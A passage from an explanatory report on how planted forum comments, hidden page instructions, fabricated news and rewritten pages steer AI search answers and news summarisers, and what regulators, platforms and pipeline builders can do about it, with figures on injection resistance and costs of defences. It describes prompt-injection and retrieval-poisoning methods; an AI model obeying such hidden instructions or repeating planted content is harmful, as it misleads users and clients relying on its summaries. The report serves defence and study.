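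Google recommends that platforms keep such pages out of search by default if users only mean to share them by link. It also suggests alerts for sudden jumps in new public pages, or for "a small number of users generating a large share of indexable URLs". Such an alert would probably catch an account that publishes 500 articles a day, but it wouldn't catch the attack in the Cornell Tech study, which needed only about 13 words on a page that people already wanted search engines to find.

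Forum moderators therefore have to read the comments. One supplements community changed its rules after the Cornell Tech study. Nobody has measured whether the new rules reduced the number of planted recommendations that reach AI agents. They should help, because the agents in the study repeated planted text only when they received it.

Speed matters because an AI product can keep citing a post after it is deleted, as Doubao did. Search companies could help by revisiting a page as soon as a platform reports removing spam from it.

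### Regulators

China has acted most directly. In March 2026 a consumer-rights programme on Chinese television showed AI assistants recommending a product that didn't exist. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then began a campaign against the practice.

After the broadcast and the regulator's campaign, ranked lists made up a much smaller share of the articles from the paid network that Tang and colleagues were tracking. The network still promoted the bicycle brand, mostly in other formats and often from the same accounts. The publicity and the campaign seem to have affected the content of the vendor's articles more than its decision to keep publishing them. The study can't separate the regulator's influence from that of the broadcast or any action by the platforms.

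European Union regulators have so far affected the rules against spam more than spam itself. In November 2025, the European Commission opened proceedings over Google's site reputation policy under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies treat businesses that depend on them. According to EUbusiness, the Commission had indications that Google was demoting news publishers whose sites carried material from commercial partners. The Commission considered such material a common and legitimate source of income for publishers.

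Google gave way in part, announcing in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from August 30 manual actions under the policy would no longer affect results shown to users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the section in question as separate from the rest of the site and, over time, rank it on its own merits. The policy stays the same elsewhere, according to a report carried by Euronext. Google calls the change an adjustment and warns that applying the law too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

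ITIF, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, sides with Google in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), arguing that the policy protected users from low-quality pages that borrow a respected site's reputation. The publishers also have a reasonable complaint. A newspaper that loses its coupon income may have to cut reporters, and Google, which wrote the rule, competes with the paper to sell advertising.

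Because of the change, Google now treats a sponsored page under a manual action differently in Paris and in London, which creates a natural experiment. Researchers could run the same searches in both cities, before and after Google imposes the manual action, and count how often AI Overviews cite the page.

Europe also has the Digital Services Act, which seems better suited to planted text. It requires very large search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. In March 2024 the Commission used it to ask Google, Bing and several social networks how they were handling risks from generative AI, including false answers and the automated manipulation of services. Such a request does not amount to a finding that a company broke the law.

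US consumer law bans deceptive business practices. A 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule also prohibits a company from presenting a website it controls as a source of independent reviews of products that include its own. The rule would apply to a fake review site built to win AI recommendations, but less clearly to a company that ranks itself first on a blog under its own name. Neither the US rules nor the Digital Services Act appears to have led to a penalty for planting text in an AI answer.

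### Where does optimisation end?

Google encourages publishers who want to be found online. On the day it extended its spam policy to AI answers, Google (2026) also announced a guide to appearing in them. The guide recommends clear headings, original material and pages that software can read. Tarnbrook Valves could follow all of this advice when it publishes its half-year results without harming anyone.

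In the guide, Google bases the limit on the company's purpose. A company may answer its customers' questions, but it breaks the scaled content rule if it makes a separate page for every possible wording "primarily to manipulate rankings or generative AI responses". However, an honest company and a spammer can produce the same page. Li and colleagues got models to favour a document without changing any of its facts, and an editor could have made many of the same changes to improve the writing.

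Google's treatment of paid mentions is vaguer still. The guide lists seeking "inauthentic 'mentions'" among the things site owners don't need to do, and describes it as less helpful than it might seem. That passage doesn't forbid the practice, although the general definition of spam presumably covers it. Foundation, a marketing agency, argues that a company's presence on Reddit, YouTube and LinkedIn matters more than Google acknowledges, and asks where spreading the word ends and inauthentic mentions begin. Foundation has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Asking happy customers to write about a firm on Reddit, for example, falls somewhere between waiting for them to do so and inventing them.

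Small companies also object to unequal treatment. Ray found that well-known brands could publish self-ranking lists and still get recommended, while obscure ones usually couldn't. Google may be relying on what independent sites say, which is a sensible way to choose, but a new company still looks like a spammer for doing what a famous one can do without penalty. *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example* (Southern, 2026) reported in November that the advice to marketers keeps getting stricter.

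One argument for a vague rule is that spammers can work around a precise one. The bicycle brand's articles show how quickly a vendor drops a format that has attracted attention. If Google defined a self-ranking list exactly, it would have to rewrite the definition every few months.

Tests based on what outsiders can observe would still be fairer than guesses about purpose. Google's staff already use some when they review a site under the reputation policy. They look at who claims authorship, whether the host exercises editorial control, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. In July 2026 Google also added a guideline on fake reviews and on reviews whose writers received an undisclosed reward. By tests like these, a paid article is manipulation if it conceals who paid for it, and so is a web page containing instructions to software that are hidden from people. Lists in which a company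 ranks itself would mostly pass, since readers can see whose website they are on. Readers lose that protection when an AI answer repeats the ranking without naming its source, and the company that runs the AI is responsible.

Deciding who should do the policing is harder. Buyers of placements know they paid, so requiring them to disclose it would add almost no burden. Platforms can see which accounts act together, but much of the work falls on volunteer moderators, who earn nothing from the AI products that use their forums. Search and AI companies see the most and have the most money to spend on it, but their mistakes also do the most damage, as the European publishers complained.

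For promotional text, regulators have good reason to start with the buyer. A vendor can replace its accounts, but its articles have to name the client, which gives a regulator someone to question. The name doesn't prove that the client paid, because a rival could buy suspicious-looking praise for a competitor for $14 and then report it. This approach fails for damaging stories. The only company named in the false insolvency report is the victim, Tarnbrook Valves, and the text doesn't identify whoever paid for it. In such cases, only the site that hosts the story, the search engine that indexes it and the company whose AI repeats it can act quickly.

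## What can the builder of a news pipeline do, and at what price?

The credit insurer in the Tarnbrook example runs its own pipeline, so it can add a defence at any stage between the source list and the alert without waiting for a search engine or a regulator. Most defences against hidden instructions have only minor drawbacks, but defences against false reports have bigger ones because software that filters out invented news tends to remove genuine news too.

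### Removing hidden text and marking the rest

The insurer can filter out hidden instructions by opening each page in an automated browser and keeping only what a visitor would see. The program also has to check each passage's size, colour and position to catch transparent, tiny or white-on-white text. This would have removed the hidden line in Tarnbrook's half-year results and kept the recall in the summary.

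Displaying each page and keeping only the visible text would remove most of the instructions that Khodayari and Acharya found on real pages, but it would not remove visible instructions. The insurer has to pay for the computing time to display every page, and it loses some useful text, such as picture descriptions and sections that open only when someone clicks. Stripping out the markup without checking the styling is cheaper but lets some hidden text through.

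Hidden text is also a useful warning sign, so software can compare a page's full text with its visible text and hold the page if they differ a lot. In Gibney's email test, nearly half of the text the model received was invisible.

The software can then mark what remains as data. Besides putting the usual markers around each passage, some developers change the passage itself, for example by putting an unusual character between words, so that the model can recognise it as data throughout. Marking requires few resources, but the model can still follow an instruction inside a marked passage.

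### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The operator's come first and the user's next, while text from a web page or an outside tool has no authority. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) introduces IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks with Python programs that grade the answers. OpenAI compared its small model GPT-5-Mini with a version trained on these tasks.

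| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions conflict with the user's | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer's instructions conflict with the user's | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System instructions conflict with the developer's | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Difficult science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The trained model was also better at resisting injections in tool output, which is closer to what a news summariser faces, but it became a somewhat worse chatbot. A builder who rents a commercial model can't retrain it this way, but one who runs an open model could use the tasks and grading programs, which are public.

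### How well do recent models resist injection?

AI companies report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company.

The software around the model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time without safeguards, and that the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards was 0.5%. A builder who connects a model to other software should check whether the same safeguards apply there.

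Vulnerability also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, according to an earlier VentureBeat article, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and an average can hide a few weak points where attacks succeed almost every time.

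News is a riskier input to a model than a user's own messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks made directly through the chat and higher ones against attacks that came through tools and external content.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because their tests differ. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings against an attacker that adapts to the model's responses. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only against known attacks on connectors, which link a chatbot to outside services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

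These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most of them concern agents that click, type or use tools, so they don't show how often a hidden instruction would make a summary omit a product recall. A builder can measure that by adding harmless instructions to private copies of news pages and counting how many summaries change.

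### A summariser that can only write

Since no model resists every injection, the insurer should limit what a successful one can do. One program can fetch the pages, the model can summarize them, and another program with fixed rules can decide whether to send the summary. The model needs no email account, client files, web browser or memory of earlier sessions. Without these, an attacker like the one in the Superhuman case would have nothing to steal and no way to send data out.

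The drawback is that the model can't follow up a doubtful report by searching for a denial, so the builder has to program that check or leave it to a person. An injection can still change the summary.

### Approved lists and blocked platforms

None of these measures would stop the false insolvency report, which contains no instructions. A list of approved sources would stop it, as long as the fake regional paper isn't on the list and no approved source repeats the story. Zhang and Stadie didn't test such lists, but they point out that their attacker could publish through paid press-release wires that would be on a list. The false Litecoin announcement was published through such a wire in 2021.

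A builder can instead accept most sources and block platforms for user-generated content (UGC), where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tried this with the research agent Co-STORM, blocking eight such platforms and asking the same 176 questions as before.

| Average per question | All sources | UGC blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
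| Length of the report in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Blocking these platforms keeps out any comment planted on them, but not text on hacked sites or on open platforms missing from the list. According to the paper's abstract, blocking degrades the reports, though the measured loss was tiny. Zhang and colleagues caution that the quality score, which came from another LLM, mostly reflects how well the agent's model writes. The score could easily stay high even if the reports lost first-hand experience. A news pipeline would probably lose more than a shopping guide, since residents may post about a factory fire hours before any newspaper reports it.

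### Filters that judge one passage at a time

The builder can filter the search results. Zhang and Stadie had the forecasting model read each of the five retrieved passages separately and judge whether it was fabricated. The software deleted the passages judged fabricated, and the model made its forecast from the rest.

The filter removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles. It cut the share of opposing stock forecasts that reversed from 74% to 23%, close to the 20% that reversed in a similar system when the article never reached the model. But it also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles in a control test, so it wouldn't be much use in a news product.

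The filter also made forecasts less confident. Even with no attack, only 37% of confident forecasts stayed confident and kept the same direction. In 5% of cases the filter deleted every passage, so the model forecast from the question alone. A summariser left with no passages should report that it found no usable news.

The filter was much weaker against genuine articles with one altered fact, removing only 35% of them. These articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. A judge that sees a single passage has to rely largely on how it reads, and nearly all of the text in these articles is real reporting.

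Commercial filters may not offer even this much protection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails screen for things like injected instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant text, according to Zhang and Stadie, who had to adapt the idea to fabricated news themselves.

Cheaper statistical filters performed poorly in the Cornell Tech study. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones, using three measures of how predictable the wording was. Given one snippet of each kind, the best measure would identify the planted one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The planted text was more fluent than the ordinary posts, so a filter that deletes odd-looking text would remove ordinary posts more often than planted ones.

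They also calculated how many more model calls it would take to have an LLM screen the results. Checking only user-generated content would add 7% to 11%, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They didn't measure how much planted text the screening would catch.

Checking the finished report didn't help either. Reports with a planted recommendation closely resembled clean reports on the same question, more so than clean reports on related questions resembled one another. This comparison makes the attack look harder to detect, because two reports on the same question should be similar anyway. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a better baseline. But an operator has no clean version to compare with.

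### Pages rewritten to win citations

A filter for falsehoods doesn't catch pages whose true content has been rewritten to attract citations. Li and colleagues found that such rewriting succeeded about half the time, and they built a defence called GEO Defender. They trained the reranker to place the original version of a page, and other relevant pages, above the rewritten version. They also gave the answering model written advice about using sources, which another LLM had developed by comparing successful and failed defences.

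| Defence, average of five models | Answers that used the rewritten page |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Filter for unpredictable text | 50.0% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% |

The training needed only 36 examples from three rewriting methods, and the defence also worked on four methods that weren't in the training examples. On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut the rate from 45% to 10%, so a builder could get most of the benefit without the written advice. The fixed warning worked better on GPT-5.5 than on most of the other models, but partly because it made the model use fewer sources of any kind.

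Li and colleagues report that GEO Defender preserved an average of 94% of the use of ordinary pages. Two models raised that average by using more ordinary pages than they did without any attack. The other three averaged 87%, almost the same as with no defence, so GEO Defender itself had little effect on their use of ordinary pages.

The defence's harm to honest publishers who edit their pages is less clear. The rewritten pages were still accurate, and some would have deserved a citation before the rewrite. An editor who adds statistics and a clearer structure to help readers might lose visibility, because the reranker has no information about why anyone made the changes. GEO Defender also isn't designed to detect a false report such as the one about Tarnbrook.

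### Comparing sources with one another

A pipeline can also check whether sources agree, as long as it counts copies of the same report as one source. Zhang and Stadie suggest grouping near-identical articles and requiring several independent sources, but they haven't tested this or measured how much genuine news it would discard. They also suggest giving less weight to single-source events, which would need no extra model calls in a system like the AIA Forecaster.

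Such rules delay exclusives. If a local reporter is the only one to discover that Tarnbrook really can't pay its suppliers, the insurer's clients won't hear about it until someone else confirms it.

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a more elaborate comparison, intended to make honest reporting the best way for a publisher to appear in summaries. It works in five steps:

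1. Divide the retrieved sources at random into two groups.
2. Summarise each group and split the summary into separate claims.
3. Record whether each source supports, contradicts or ignores each claim from the other group's summary, so that no source can influence the claims used to judge it.
4. Score each source by how informatively it agrees with the others.
5. Drop the sources with low scores and write a new summary from the rest.

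For source *i*, another source *j* and claim *k*, the score is:

*S*(*r*ᵢₖ, *r*ⱼₖ) − *S*(*r*ᵢₗ, *r*ⱼₘ)

Here *r*ᵢₖ is source *i*'s position on claim *k*, and *S* is 1 if two positions are both "supports" or both "contradicts", and 0 otherwise. The second term compares the sources' positions on two different claims, *l* and *m*, to estimate how often they would match regardless of content. The software averages the result over all claims and all other sources.

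Suppose source *j* supports half of a long list of claims and contradicts the other half. A source that takes the same position as *j* on every claim scores about 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A source that contradicts every claim matches *j* half the time on both terms, so it scores about 0.5 − 0.5, or zero.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions, with seven sources for each question. Four sources were reliable, one was accurate but had little detail, one was deceptive and one contained an injection. An ordinary summary answered 25% of the questions correctly in one set and 16% in the other. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported raised this to 39% and 38%, and their method raised it to 72% and 77%. In another test, they added four sources that contradicted every claim. Simple majority scoring rewarded these four for agreeing with one another, but their method scored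 them near zero.

Copies of a specific lie are a harder problem. The six pages that carry the Tarnbrook story would agree on the insolvency and disagree with the accurate reports, and this pattern can earn a high score. The mathematical guarantees assume that sources report independently once the truth of a claim is fixed. Copied articles break that assumption, so the insurer would have to remove them first. It also couldn't change publishers' incentives by itself, since few publishers care about appearing in one insurer's alerts.

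The method cost about $0.07 per question with a small, cheap model. The same number of tokens would cost about $6.60 with Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Jiang and colleagues suggest running the method on a sample of questions to build up reputations for sources, which would be far cheaper than running it on every question.

### Partitioned retrieval

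Partitioned retrieval limits how much any one article can affect an answer. The software divides the archive into parts, with each article in only one. It then searches each part, runs the model separately on each set of results, and reports the median answer.

Suppose the insurer divides its archive into five parts and uses each one separately to estimate how likely it is that Tarnbrook is insolvent. Without planted articles, the five estimates are 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 12%. Any run whose input includes a planted article produces an estimate of 95%.

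| Parts with a planted article | Answers in order | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 | 7% | 7.6% |
| One | 4, 7, 9, 12, 95 | 9% | 25.4% |
| Two | 7, 9, 12, 95, 95 | 12% | 43.6% |
| Three | 9, 12, 95, 95, 95 | 95% | 61.2% |

If two of five parts are poisoned, the median moves a little but stays within the range of the honest answers. If three are poisoned, the attacker has a majority and controls the result. In general, the median of an odd number of parts *n* can tolerate (*n* − 1)/2 poisoned ones.

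If the software assigns articles to parts at random, the attacker can't choose where the copies go. Three copies would land in three different parts 48% of the time, and four copies would reach at least three parts 77% of the time. For the attack to work, the search in each of those parts also has to find the copy.

Zhang and Stadie used eight parts, and reversals fell from 82% to 14% when the fabricated article reached only one run instead of all eight. But four differently written versions of the story raised reversals to 38%, about the same as the 33% without partitioning. The defence also reduced the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third, because the median discounts true news that reaches only one run.

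This is a serious drawback for news about small firms. Summaries have no median, but each run could answer whether Tarnbrook has filed for insolvency, and the software could take the majority answer. If the filing is real but only one report covers it, the four runs without that report will find nothing and outvote the one that has it. Partitioning therefore suits subjects that many outlets cover independently.

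### Using both defences

Zhang and Stadie then ran the filter inside each of the eight parts. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. About 9% reversed when Zhang and Stadie reran the undefended system with no planted article.

| Planted in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| One invented article | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| Four versions of it | 38.5% | 10.6% |
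| One genuine article with an altered fact | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| Four versions of it | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| Eight versions | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| Sixteen versions | 25.9% | 17.9% |

The filter and partitioning together withstood four invented or four altered articles, because the filter removed nearly all the invented ones and partitioning limited the effect of the altered ones. Sixteen altered articles, the most that Zhang and Stadie tested, defeated the combination by a criterion they had set in advance. Even then, most of the opposing forecasts didn't reverse, and the estimate rests on only 42 questions.

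This protection has drawbacks even on days without an attack. The combined defence changed 29% of clean decisions. A plain rerun changed 9%, so the defence itself accounts for roughly 20 percentage points. It also discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read, and the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%.

Each forecast also needed 48 model calls, 40 to filter passages and eight to forecast, where the simplest system needs one. Each filter call reads only one passage of about 220 words, so the 48 calls read at most 17,600 words of news, 16 times as much as a single forecast from five passages. At Fable 5.2's input price, reading that news costs about 19 cents instead of one cent, not counting instructions and output.

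Many builders can't use the combination, because partitioning requires control of the index. The insurer could divide an archive it collects itself, but not the index of a search engine it rents. Of the two defences, only the filter was available for systems that search the open web. Isolating sources from one another after the search might work as a substitute for partitioning, but Zhang and Stadie didn't test it.

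### What approved lists cost small outlets

An approved list looks less burdensome by comparison, but much of the burden falls on small, local and new publications. A newspaper founded last month by laid-off reporters has a new domain, few incoming links and no record of accuracy, just like the fake regional paper. If it isn't on the list, it gets no citations, which makes it harder to build the reputation it needs to be added. If many companies buy the same list, one analyst's omission can keep a paper out of all their products.

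A closed list of sources also hurts readers. Suppose unlisted local sites would give the insurer 100 true early warnings of insolvencies in a year and two false ones. A closed list would block all 102. Checking each warning against the public register would stop the false ones and lose few of the true ones, although a true warning may come before the official filing that would confirm it.

A list with a middle category would be fairer. The software could collect articles from unknown outlets but not send clients a damaging claim that only those outlets had reported. An outlet could move up by naming its owners and editors, correcting its mistakes and building a record of reports that others later confirm. It would lose its place if its domain changed owners.

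### Citations and human review

Citations are easy to add and help readers judge a claim, especially if the summary names the outlet in the sentence itself. "A three-week-old website reports that Tarnbrook has filed for insolvency" gives a client a reason to hesitate that a numbered link to the same page does not. But a citation shows only where a claim came from, and few readers seem to follow the link.

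Citations are more useful to the operator. If the pipeline records which passages it used for each summary, the insurer can find every alert that relied on the fake paper and send corrections. Zhang and Stadie also recommend tracing each forecast to the passages behind it, since the forecast may have depended on one new article.

Human reviewers can find evidence that no retrieved page contains, but they are expensive. If the insurer produces 2,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to review, it needs about 42 editors working eight-hour days. If it reviews only damaging claims that rest on a single original report, and these make up 2% of alerts, one editor can check all 40 in under seven hours. Sending editors everything a filter flags would be less practical, because Zhang and Stadie's filter rejected a third of genuine passages.

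The editor needs to see the original page as well as the summary, which wouldn't reveal an omitted recall.
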